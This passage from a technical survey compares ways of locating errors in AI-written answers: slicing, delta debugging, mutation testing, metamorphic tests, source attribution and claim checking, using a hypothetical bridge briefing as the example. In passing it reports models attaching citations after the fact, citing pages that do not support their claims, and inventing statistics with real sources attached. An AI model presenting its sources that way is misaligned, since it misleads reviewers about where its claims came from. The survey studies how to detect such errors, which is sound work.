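A slice shows which claims could have caused a wrong result but doesn't use evidence from other runs. A spectrum uses that evidence but includes claims unrelated to the result. *Combining Dynamic Slicing and Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2025) joins the two for Java programs. It gives each test a separate column, with its own verdict, for every output value. A statement counts as present in a column only if it belongs to the dynamic slice of that output value. The paper then applies the usual spectrum formulas.

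The experiment covered 22 small programs with faults planted by hand. The table gives the average number of correct statements a programmer using Ochiai would read before reaching the fault.

| Programs | Coverage alone | With slices |
|---|---|---|
| First set, one output each | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Second set, one output each | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| First set again, most programs with several outputs | 4.9 | 2.2 |

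In the first experiment, the slicing tool sometimes left the faulty statement out of the slice, and for one fault the wasted effort rose from 9 statements to 26. This is the same failure as the missing arrow in the bridge briefing. Separate verdicts on several outputs more than made up for it. (The paper describes the gain in the third experiment as 5% to 15%, but a fall from 4.9 to 2.2 is more than half.)

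The same combination would make the bridge spectrum more robust. With a verdict on the years of service, only S3, S5 and S7 would stay in the table, and S7 and S3 would still come first. Coincidences in the sampled answers could no longer push the toll or the main span to the top, because neither is in the slice of S7. If a judge model wrongly passed two of the failing answers, S3 would stay in second place instead of dropping to ninth.

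S9 would still need a verdict of its own, because it lies outside the slice of S7.

### Which answers have enough dependence

Derivations, calculations and proofs contain many dependencies between claims, but lists of separate facts contain hardly any. A person's birthplace doesn't follow from their employer, for example, and a model that has to draw arrows between such facts will invent them. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw dependency graphs for model-written biographies, they got results that they call "nonsensical", including claims that depended on each other in a circle.

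Too much dependence can also make slicing useless. If every step of a derivation uses the one before it, the backward slice of the answer is the entire derivation. The reviewer can still use the order of the steps if they can look up intermediate results. When there is a single root error, the results before it are right and those after it are normally wrong, so checking the middle result halves the search, and a chain of 100 steps would take at most seven checks.

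Slicing saves the reviewer the most work when an answer contains several separate lines of reasoning and the reviewer doubts the conclusion of one. A market report might be like this, since its forecasts, totals and closing summary depend on figures given elsewhere, while its company histories mostly stand alone. In the bridge briefing, seven of the ten sentences have no arrows, so the backward slice of each is just the sentence itself.

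Even a sparse graph can help reviewers decide what to check first, because an error in one sentence will spread to the sentences that rely on it. One simple rule would be to multiply each sentence's risk by the number of sentences in its forward slice. If S3 and S9 each had a 50% risk of being false, S3 would come first, since checking it could expose two errors. In a list of separate facts, every forward slice contains one sentence, so the rule gives the same order as the risk scores alone.

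## Changing parts of the answer and testing again

A dependency graph shows which sentences ought to affect one another. Changing a sentence and running everything again tests more directly whether it affects the result. Software engineers have two main methods for doing this. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input, and mutation-based localisation alters statements in the program. A related technique, metamorphic testing, checks whether a model's judgement of a claim stays the same when the claim is reworded and reverses when it is negated.

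### Delta debugging

Delta debugging starts with an input that makes a program fail and removes as much of it as possible while the failure persists. According to Saarland University's project page, all it requires is an automated test for the failure. The procedure, which Zeller calls ddmin, works as follows:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each. If a half still fails, keep only that half and start again.
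2. If no part fails alone, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If the remainder fails, continue with it.
3. If every remainder passes, split the input into smaller parts and repeat. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

*Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Kapugama, 2026) gives the example of a function that should count the letters a and e in a word but looks for d instead of e, so it returns 2 for "accurate" instead of 3. Six more runs, each on half of the last failing string, reduce the word to the one letter that exposes the fault. "Accu" passes and "rate" fails, then "ra" passes and "te" fails, and finally "t" passes and "e" fails.

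For an input of n elements, ddmin needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. Ten sentences would therefore take between about 3 and 130 tests. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the result is only a local minimum, so a smaller failing input may exist.

To apply this to the bridge briefing, suppose the reviewer knows that the bridge was in service for 67 years. They give a model some of the sentences S1 to S6 and ask how long the bridge was in service. The test fails if the model gives a figure other than 67. Assume that the model uses only the sentences it receives and says so when it can't tell, which counts as a pass. Neither half fails alone, because the opening year is in S3 and the closing year is in S5. After 15 tests, ddmin arrives at S3 and S5, the same two sentences that the slice of S7 contains, and nobody had to draw any arrows. It doesn't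 show which of the two is wrong. (Some attribution methods remove source passages from the model's input in a similar way.)

#### Turning the runs into a spectrum

Kapugama's tool, DDMIN-LOC, reuses these runs as a test suite, so a programmer can build a spectrum from a single failing input. In the letter-counting example, ddmin produces four failing runs and three passing ones. The faulty line and three correct lines execute in all seven runs, so these four lines tie with an Ochiai score of 0.76.

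The same problem appears in the evaluation on 136 programs of 11 to 115 lines. When DDMIN-LOC ranked statements by coverage alone, the median EXAM score was around 0.5 or higher, no better than reading the lines in random order. With Ochiai or Jaccard, adding scores for the conditions in the code lowered the median to 0.19. Kapugama took the verdicts from a correct version of each program.

For the bridge briefing, shrinking provides better runs than sampling, because each sentence is missing from some of them. In the ten sampled answers, most of the true sentences appeared every time and got the same score. Counting the original six sentences as a run, the 16 runs from shrinking give S5 an Ochiai score of 0.79 and S3 0.75, with S6 next at 0.63. S5 is ahead of S3 only because of how ddmin happened to split the sentences.

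### Altering one statement at a time

Mutation-based localisation makes small changes to a faulty program, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. In *Hybrid-MUSE*, Moon, Kim and colleagues describe a method called MUSE. It is based on the expectation that changing a faulty statement is more likely to make failing tests pass than changing a correct one, and less likely to break tests that used to pass.

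If k changes to a statement affect at least one test result, its suspiciousness score is

1/(k + 1) × the sum over those changes of [a/(A + 1) − b/(B + 1)]

where a is the number of failing tests that a change makes pass, and b is the number of passing tests that it makes fail. A and B are the totals of a and b over all changes to the program.

In the MUSE paper's example, a function should store the larger of two numbers, x and y, but its first line stores −x instead of x. Two of five tests fail. Ochiai ranks two correct lines above the faulty one, which ties with two others. MUSE tries two changes to each of the six lines. Replacing −x with x makes both failing tests pass, while the other change to that line breaks one passing test. Across all 12 changes, failing tests are made to pass 3 times (A) and passing tests are broken 19 times (B), so the faulty line scores ⅓ × [(0/4 − 1/20) + (2/4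 − 0/20)], or 0.15. The next-highest score is 0.02.

Moon and colleagues tested MUSE on 51 faulty versions of five C programs. A change to a faulty statement made 13.3 failing tests pass on average, compared with 2.0 for a change to a correct one. With MUSE alone, a programmer would read 6.7% of the executed statements before reaching the fault, compared with 9.3% with Op2, the best of the three coverage formulas. Adding MUSE's score to Jaccard's reduced the share to 1.65%. The combination helped most in seven versions where MUSE had no useful change to a faulty statement, and so no evidence about it.

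Making and testing these changes takes a lot of computation. MUSE made about 66 changes per statement and 98,000 per program version, which took 25 machines an average of 22 minutes per version.

The accuracy may also be partly due to planted faults, which 27 of the 51 versions contained. A planted fault is often a single small edit, which a tool that makes small edits can undo. For each change it makes, a related tool called Metallaxis applies Ochiai to the tests whose results changed, even if no failing test then passes. Metallaxis fell from first place to last when Pearson and colleagues moved from artificial faults to real ones.

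### Editing one sentence of a briefing

For text, the reviewer can edit one sentence, have the model rewrite everything after it, and repeat the check. Deleting or negating a sentence shows whether later text depends on it, but usually only the right correction fixes a wrong figure. The table shows what would happen in the bridge briefing if the model always computed the years of service from the two dates.

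| Edit | Years of service in the new S7 | Check against 67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Fails |
| S3: opened in 1931 instead of 1934 | 67 | Passes |
| S3: opened in 1936 | 62 | Fails |
| S4: no toll | 64 | Fails |
| S5: closed in 2001 instead of 1998 | 67 | Passes |
| S9: the cables were repairable | 64 | Fails |

Correcting S3 repairs S7, which identifies S3 as the root error. The spectrum from sampled answers had ranked S3 second. Changing S9 doesn't affect the check because S9 is outside the slice of S7. This would be true even if S9 came first in the briefing.

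The edit to S5 passes the check even though it replaces a true year with a false one. A pass shows that changing the sentence can produce the right figure, but not that the sentence was wrong. In a program, a bad fix often breaks other tests, and MUSE lowers the score when that happens. This reviewer has only one check, so no other check can expose the bad edit. Looking up the closing year as well would rule out the edit.

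This kind of test also needs a replacement to try, such as 1931. A tool can try every arithmetic operator in a line of code, but it can't sensibly try every year or every possible finding of an inspection report. Sampled answers can supply some replacements. Four of the ten gave 1931, but none gave a different account of the cables.

Rewriting also affects only the text after the edit. If the briefing had opened with the sentence about 64 years of service, correcting the date further down would not change it. The reviewer could instead remove that sentence, keep the rest, and ask the model for the number of years at the end.

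#### Chance and interactions

A model may write something different each time even if nothing has changed. Setting it to always choose the most likely word doesn't fully prevent this, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies. An edit can therefore appear to succeed or fail by luck.

The ten sampled answers give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Three of the four that gave 1931 also gave 67 years, as did one of the six that gave 1934. If rewrites behave the same way, a single rewrite would fail the check a quarter of the time even after the right correction to S3. If the reviewer also edited S1, S2, S4 and S6, which have no bearing on the years of service, at least one of those edits would pass 52% of the time. With five rewrites per edit and a majority vote, the right correction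 would pass 90% of the time, and the chance of any irrelevant edit passing would fall to 13%.

More rewrites don't help when errors interact. If S5 also had the wrong year, 1999, the briefing would give 65 years of service. Correcting only S3 gives 68 and correcting only S5 gives 64, so both edits fail the check even though each fixes a real error. Finding this pair means editing two sentences at a time, and S1 to S6 alone form 15 pairs. Repetition can also hide an error. If S2 already gave 1934 as the opening year, deleting S3 would probably change nothing.

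Rewriting can also introduce errors into correct sentences, so it is safer to use the rewrites only for diagnosis and to correct the original briefing.

### Metamorphic testing

The experiments so far depend on knowing one correct value. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing outputs with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels the sentiment of a sentence. Its label for "The movie is good" should stay the same if "excellent" replaces "good". If the label changes, at least one of the two labels is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right one.

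Rewording a factual claim without changing its meaning should leave its truth value the same, and negating the claim should reverse it. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, which computes a score based on this principle. A model answers a question in one short statement, then writes several rewordings and negations of the statement. In separate requests, the same model judges whether each variant is true.

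| Model's judgement | Penalty for a rewording | Penalty for a negation |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False | 1 | 0 |

MetaQA averages the penalties to get a score and flags an answer that scores at least 0.5. In one example, a model wrote that humans use about 10% of their brains. Nearly all its sampled answers repeated this, so SelfCheckGPT gave the claim a low score of 0.2. But when the model judged the variants, it rejected the rewordings and accepted most of the negations, which gave a MetaQA score of 0.75. MetaQA can catch some errors that sampling misses because a model may reject a myth when it judges a statement, even though it repeats the myth in its answers.

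The test can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly but consistently treats the bridge's cables as beyond repair, it will accept every rewording of S9 and reject every negation, giving S9 a perfect score of 0. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a shared limitation of tests that rely on a model's consistency.

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions from three datasets, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. MetaQA had a higher average F1 score with all four models. With GPT-4o it scored 0.584 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.403, and with Mistral 0.435 to 0.205. MetaQA still missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers, while SelfCheckGPT missed 69%. The paper reports setting every model's temperature to 0.1. If that included the samples for SelfCheckGPT, the method would have had little disagreement to detect.

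Negations are another source of mistakes. One "negation" of the claim about brains was that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, which means the same as the original. The model correctly rejected it, but MetaQA adds no penalty when the model rejects a negation, so the faulty negation lowered the false claim's score.

MetaQA scores a short answer as a whole and doesn't identify which parts are unreliable. A reviewer could run it on each sentence of a briefing, but its results come from short answers.

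#### Testing each claim against a source

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) applies the same penalties to answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. It splits the answer into claims, writes variants of each, and has a model judge the variants against the documents instead of from memory. It then scores each claim, can use these scores to highlight parts of the answer, and gives the whole answer the score of its worst claim.

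This would catch S9 if the inspection report were among the documents. The report contradicts every rewording and supports every negation, so S9 would score 1. A claim that the documents don't mention would score 0.5. Reviewers could sensibly check contradicted claims first, then unmentioned ones, then supported ones. But asking a model once whether the documents support the original claim would give the same three levels, so the variants help only when the model's judgement depends on the wording.

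The evaluation doesn't show how well MetaRAG localises errors, because the annotators labelled only whole answers. It covers 67 chatbot answers based on internal documents at Forvia, a car-parts company. One of the best versions had an average F1 score of 0.94 over five runs. Sok and colleagues chose it from 26 versions using the same 67 answers. They had also added or removed unsupported details in some of the answers to balance the set. Both choices probably make the score higher than it would be on other data.

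### Retromorphic testing

Retromorphic testing traces a program's output back to its input. If a model writes an answer from documents, a second program searches them for passages that each claim could have come from. A claim with no such passage fails. Like the other methods in this section, retromorphic testing needs no reference answer, but it doesn't edit anything.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each sentence of an answer into claims and compares every claim with overlapping windows of 25 source sentences. A model then checks each claim again against the full source, because the evidence may be spread over several windows. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. The tool marks the matching span of the answer and shows any evidence it found.

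Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o mini on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on source texts. They compared it with LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported words, and with Vectara's commercial scorer. They also adapted MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT to use the source. The last two columns count characters of text.

| Method | F1 for whole answers, 408 answers | F1 for whole answers, 2,675 answers | Unsupported text that it marks (2,675 answers) | Marked text that is unsupported (2,675 answers) |
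|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.776 | 0.845 | 58.6% | 39.9% |
| LettuceDetect | 0.371 | 0.681 | 29.4% | 72.7% |
| Vectara | 0.424 | 0.724 | – | – |
| MetaQA, adapted | 0.352 | 0.182 | – | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, adapted | 0.244 | 0.286 | – | – |

RT4CHART misses 41% of the unsupported text, while LettuceDetect misses 71%. However, 60% of the text RT4CHART marks is actually supported, partly because it often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. A reviewer who needs to catch as many errors as possible would choose RT4CHART, and one with very little time might prefer LettuceDetect.

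Checking claims one at a time matters much more for localising errors than for detecting them. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the source and the answer in a single prompt and asked for the unsupported spans. On the smaller set, its F1 score for whole answers was 0.727, close to RT4CHART's 0.776, but its score for spans was 0.081, compared with RT4CHART's 0.404. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GLM-4.7 in RT4CHART raised the share of flawed answers it flagged in the larger set from 92% to 99%, but lowered its precision from 0.78 to 0.66.

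The labels in the larger set may favour methods like RT4CHART. Yu and colleagues re-examined only the 58% of answers where a language model disagreed with the original labels. Errors that both the model and the original annotators missed would have stayed unlabelled, although a spot check of 70 of the other answers found more than 98% of the labels correct.

### Model calls per sentence

The table compares the computation each method needs, assuming one claim per sentence. The figures for editing and rewriting are based on one call to propose three edits and five rewrites of each. MetaQA uses ten variants, as its paper recommends, and MetaRAG uses two rewordings and two negations. For RT4CHART, the source is 100 sentences long, which makes six windows.

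| Method | Calls per sentence | Calls for ten sentences | What it localises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and rewriting | 16 | 160 | A sentence whose change repairs a known wrong result |
| MetaQA, run on each sentence | 12 | 120 | Nothing within the statement it scores |
| MetaRAG | 6 | 61, including one to split the answer | A claim |
| RT4CHART | 8 | 80 | A span, with evidence from the source |

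Calls also differ in size. Most MetaQA and MetaRAG calls return short judgements, while each rewrite may produce most of a briefing. RT4CHART cost about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini.

Slicing can greatly reduce the number of calls that editing requires. If the reviewer edits only S3 and S5, the two sentences that S7 depends on, editing takes 32 calls instead of 160. Slicing also leaves fewer irrelevant edits that could pass the check by chance.

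## Attribution to sources

Sampling, slicing and editing cannot easily detect the error in S9, which falsely claims that the 1996 inspection report found the bridge's main cables beyond repair. Anyone who opens the report can see the mistake, because the report recommends repairing the cables. Attribution directs the reviewer to the relevant passage, and sentences can also be ranked by how strongly they are linked to their sources.

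### Support and cause

The word "attribution" covers two relations. A passage supports a sentence if a reader who accepts the passage should also accept the sentence. A passage causes a sentence if the model would probably have written something else without it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

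Searching for a sentence's support and searching for its causes give different results when a model misreads its source. Suppose the model had the inspection report in its input, with the line "The main cables are corroded and should be repaired", and turned this into S9. A search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes finds the misread line, which the reviewer needs to correct the sentence.

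A passage can also support a sentence without having caused it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory and then looks for a document to cite. If it picks a page that says Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct even though the page did not influence the answer. If it picks a page about Berlin's nightlife because the name occurs there, the citation is also incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports and influenced the statement. They found that a model had attached up to 57% of its citations after the fact.

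Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a stricter control. They took four words from a sentence in the model's answer, added them to a retrieved passage that the sentence didn't cite, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". The article about Ledger was still in the input.

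Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the citations did not move. The 57% in the original study isn't directly comparable, because that study counted only answers in which the added words reappeared. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

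A reviewer who is certifying facts mainly needs to know whether a source supports the sentence, and it hardly matters whether the model read that source before or after writing the sentence. To diagnose errors, it is more useful to know which passages led the model to write the sentence, since a passage that caused one error may have affected other sentences too. A citation is poor evidence that a sentence is right if four stray words can change which source the model cites.

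### Checking citations with an entailment model

In the most common arrangement, the model cites a source for each sentence and an entailment model then checks the citation. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses such a model to score each sentence of an answer against each snippet of evidence. One simple way to turn these scores into a ranking is to take the best snippet for each sentence:

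support(sentence) = the highest value of P(snippet implies sentence) over all snippets

The reviewer starts with the sentence with the least support. If the aim is to certify the citations as well as the facts, only snippets from the cited source should count as support.

Cited pages often don't support the claims attached to them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A tool that checks only for dead or irrelevant links would miss most of the bad citations.

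More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, but the pattern is worrying for long reports, which usually involve many searches.

These figures depend on the counting rules. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the checker was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

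A failed check also doesn't mean that the sentence is false. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in the best system, 28.5% in the next and 7.1% in the last. The paper then separates four causes of failure:

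- Nothing in the material that the responsible model received supports the sentence.
- The sentence relies on notes that had lost their own citations.
- The sentence has no citation.
- The citations cover only part of the sentence.

In the best system, only about 31% of the failures were unsupported content. Of every 100 sentences in its reports, about 41 would fail the citation check. Roughly 13 of those would contain unsupported content, and the other 28 would mainly need better citations. In the worst system, 95% of the failures were unsupported content, often an invented statistic with a real source attached. A low support score is therefore a much stronger sign of a false statement in some systems than in others.

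Labels from GPT-5 mini, the automatic judge in this study, matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences. The annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence, even with all the relevant inputs in front of them.

### Narrowing the passage

A citation to a forty-page report still leaves the reviewer with a lot to read. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight any part of an answer and ask for the exact source text behind it. The system first rewrites the highlighted words so they make sense alone, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". A language model then picks out the spans of source text that support them.

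For summaries of several news articles, this cut the average amount of source text to read from 1,682 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". For long answers to questions, it cut the average from 4,637 words to 38.

The selected spans often leave out essential information, though. In a small manual check, the full documents supported 91.5% of the facts in the summaries, but the selected spans supported only 39.0%. For long answers, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. The system might, for example, find the passage about a nominee's views but omit the words showing that the nomination was to the Supreme Court.

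These omissions would make a ranking based on the spans alone unreliable. Out of every 100 facts in the summaries, 61 would look unsupported, but the full documents support about 53 of those. It would be better to show reviewers the short spans and score each fact against a wider stretch of text.

*LMLineage* (2026), a more recent system that runs alongside an AI agent, finds the most similar stretch of text in each document, then compares the documents. This can locate the right passage even if the wording or language differs. But similarity is a poor measure of support. For example, S9 closely resembles the line about corroded cables but contradicts it on the only point that matters.

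### Removing passages to find causes

ContextCite looks for causes by removing parts of the source text and measuring how the model's behaviour changes:

1. Split the source text into d sentences and make a number of copies, each with a random selection of the sentences removed.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would write the sentence under review, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
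3. Fit a linear model, log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if the copy contains source sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source sentence i. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero, which is reasonable because usually only a few source sentences matter. This also keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

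In the bridge example, suppose the model writes S9 with probability 0.80 when the line about corroded cables is present and 0.05 when it is missing. The log-odds are 1.39 and −2.94, so the line gets a weight of about 4.3. If the model wrote S9 from memory, the probability would stay at 0.80 whichever lines were missing, and every weight would be close to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement is more likely to be wrong if the passages that led the model to write it don't support it. They gave Llama 3 8B the highest-scoring source sentences for its own answers and asked it whether each answer was correct. On two sets of 1,000 questions, it judged correctness considerably better than when it saw the whole source text.

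Later work has greatly reduced the computation this method needs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, partly by using smaller models in place of the original, and loses some accuracy. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) remove text only during training. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the model draws on each earlier word. It learns which of these parts to rely on from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new sentence then takes less than half the time of one run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from 32 or more runs.

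ContextCite needs the model's probabilities and AT2 needs the model's internal weights, so a reviewer who receives only the text of a finished briefing can't use either.

Accuracy figures for these methods mostly measure how well they identify causes rather than errors. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which traces the decisions of AI agents, ContextCite ranked a decisive sentence first in 81% of test cases and in the top three in 94%. These results provide little evidence of how well the scores would find false sentences.

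One reason to doubt a low attribution score is that the passage may be irrelevant, or the model may already have known what it contains. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared each model with a version they had trained on some of the source material. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, four attribution methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 for Llama 3 8B. None could reliably show whether information came from the passage or from what the model already knew.

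If the model had learned about the bridge's toll in training, removing the page that mentions it would change nothing. S4 would then have no apparent source even though it is true and well documented. Ranking sentences by causal scores alone would send the reviewer to many such facts.

ContextCite has a different problem with S7, the 64 years of service. When it measures a sentence, it leaves the earlier part of the answer in place, so the model can still subtract the years given in S3 and S5, whichever source passages are missing. AT2 can also trace an answer back to the model's own earlier reasoning, and the same approach might link S7 to S3.

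### References inserted as symbols

Another approach prevents some errors instead of looking for them afterwards. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, present SymGen, in which the model writes from a table of data and refers to its fields by name:

```
It opened in {{ opened }}. It was in service for {{ closed - opened }} years.
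```

A program then replaces each reference with its value, so the model can't miscopy these numbers. Readers can hover over one of them to see which field it came from.

The model can still choose the wrong field, but in 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right one. A program that instead searched the finished text for matching values chose the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number often appears in several fields.

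For the bridge briefing, SymGen would make the inherited error easy to fix. If the table gives 1934 as the opening year, the text will contain 1934 and 64 years. Correcting the table to 1931 changes these to 1931 and 67 years. SymGen would not help with S9, because "beyond repair" is ordinary prose that the model writes around the references. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The approach also needs structured data, which few briefings have.

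### Ranking the bridge briefing

Suppose the model wrote the briefing from a local history website, a council page and the inspection report. An entailment model compares each sentence with each passage and gives these invented support scores:

| Sentence | What the sources contain | Support | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| S9, cables beyond repair (false) | The report recommends repairing them | 0.02 | 1 |
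| S10, newer bridge upstream (true) | Nothing; the model wrote this from memory | 0.05 | 2 |
| S7, in service for 64 years (false) | The opening and closing years, in separate passages | 0.30 | 3 |
| S1, S2, S4, S5, S6, S8 (true) | A passage with the same information | 0.90 to 0.96 | 4 to 9 |
| S3, opened in 1934 (false) | The history website also gives 1934 | 0.97 | 10 |

With two checks, the reviewer finds the error in S9 but no error in S10, so the missed-error rate is 67%, only slightly better than the 80% average for random checks. But S9 is the error that the spectrum and the repeated answers left tied with true sentences. A third check finds S7 and lowers the rate to 33%, and following the dependency back from S7 would then lead to S3.

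#### A false source

S3 comes last because a source supports it. Entailment measures agreement with the sources, so it can't detect an error that the model copied from one of them. If the council page gave the correct year, 1931, the formula above would ignore it, because it keeps only the best match. Recording the strongest contradiction as well as the strongest support would expose the conflict, although the reviewer would still have to decide which source to trust.

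A source that doesn't exist is easier to detect, since a program can test the link. This check is worth running first because it takes almost no effort, but Onweller and colleagues found that most bad citations have working links.

#### A misread source

Attribution works best in cases like S9, where one short passage is enough to decide whether the claim is right. The ranking still depends on the checker reading that passage more accurately than the writer did. If the same model writes and checks the answer, it may make the same mistake both times.

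#### Several sources

S7 gets a low score because no single passage states the length of service. The correct figure of 67 years would get the same low score, so reviewers waste many checks on sentences like this. One remedy, used by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, is to collect all the relevant passages and test whether they support the sentence together. In this example, the website's 1934 and the council's 1998 together imply 64 years, so S7 would score well, as S3 does, and the reviewer would probably miss both.

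Sentences that combine sources deserve attention because models often get them wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. A component that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0%, counting citation mistakes.

#### An answer from memory

S10 is true, but there is no source to link it to. *CiteEval* (2025) separates such cases by classifying each sentence of an answer according to whether it restates the question, draws on retrieved passages, follows from earlier sentences or rests on the model's own knowledge. A reviewer could then check sentences that a source contradicts before those that rest on the model's own knowledge, as with MetaRAG.

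If the model wrote the whole briefing from memory, every sentence lacks a source, so the ranking is no better than a random order. Somebody then has to find evidence for each claim, as many claim-checking systems do.

### What links do for reviewers

A link to the right passage should save time even if the ranking is poor. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this with 60 people, who each judged whether four basketball summaries matched the official statistics. In two of the summaries, they could hover over a number to see its source. In the faulty summaries, one reference pointed to the wrong field, whose value differed from the original by at most two.

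Participants took about 20% less time with the links, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. They were equally likely to spot the errors with or without the links.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect. Its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, has a model mark the key facts in a question and use matching highlights wherever its answer relies on them. In a user study, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

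| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. Based on these figures, highlights would still improve overall accuracy if fewer than about 25% of answers were wrong, because the extra right answers students accepted would outnumber the extra wrong ones.

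That is the wrong measure for someone whose job is to find errors. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and reviewers work at the same speeds as the students. With highlights, a reviewer gets through 76 answers in an hour, finds 4.2 of the 7.6 errors and misses 3.4. Without them, the reviewer gets through 58 answers, finds 4.2 of the 5.8 errors and misses 1.6. The reviewer finds the same number of errors per hour either way, so the time saved comes entirely from less careful checking.

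This calculation is rough, because the students' accuracy varied widely and their answers were wrong half the time. The highlights also pointed to facts in the question, not to outside documents, so the effect on someone reviewing a cited briefing could differ.

The contrast with SymGen may come from what the links show. A SymGen reader who hovers over a wrong number sees the name of the wrong field, which reveals the mistake. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model that made the mistake also adds the highlights, and a highlighted fact can be accurate while the reasoning around it is wrong. Links that show the source's words would probably be safer than coloured text that only indicates that a source exists. Marks that signal doubt instead of support, which separate studies have tested, could affect reviewers differently.

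## Claim decomposition and checking

Claim-checking systems search for evidence themselves, so they work even when a model wrote the briefing from memory and cited nothing.

A typical system would handle S9, the false sentence about the bridge's cables, like this:

1. It splits the answer into claims. S9 yields one: the 1996 inspection report found the main cables beyond repair.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The main cables" becomes "the main cables of the Ellin Bridge".
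3. It drops anything that nobody could check. S9 stays, but "The bridge was much loved" would go.
4. It searches for evidence and, with luck, finds the inspection report.
5. A language model judges the claim against the evidence. The report recommends repairing the cables, so it contradicts the claim.
6. The system maps the verdict back to the briefing and marks S9.

Unlike repeated sampling, a search can expose S9, because the evidence comes from outside the model. It may still miss the wrong opening year in S3 if it returns only the local history website, which also gives 1934.

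### From FActScore to Claimify

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *FActScore*, using model-written biographies. They split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computed the share that Wikipedia supports. They chose units smaller than sentences because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself, which suits biographies better than market reports.

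For each of the three systems tested, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in the total, so a close score doesn't show that the checker can locate errors. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately, but a smaller Llama-based checker often gave a better estimate of the total. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, which leaves those errors unflagged for a reviewer.

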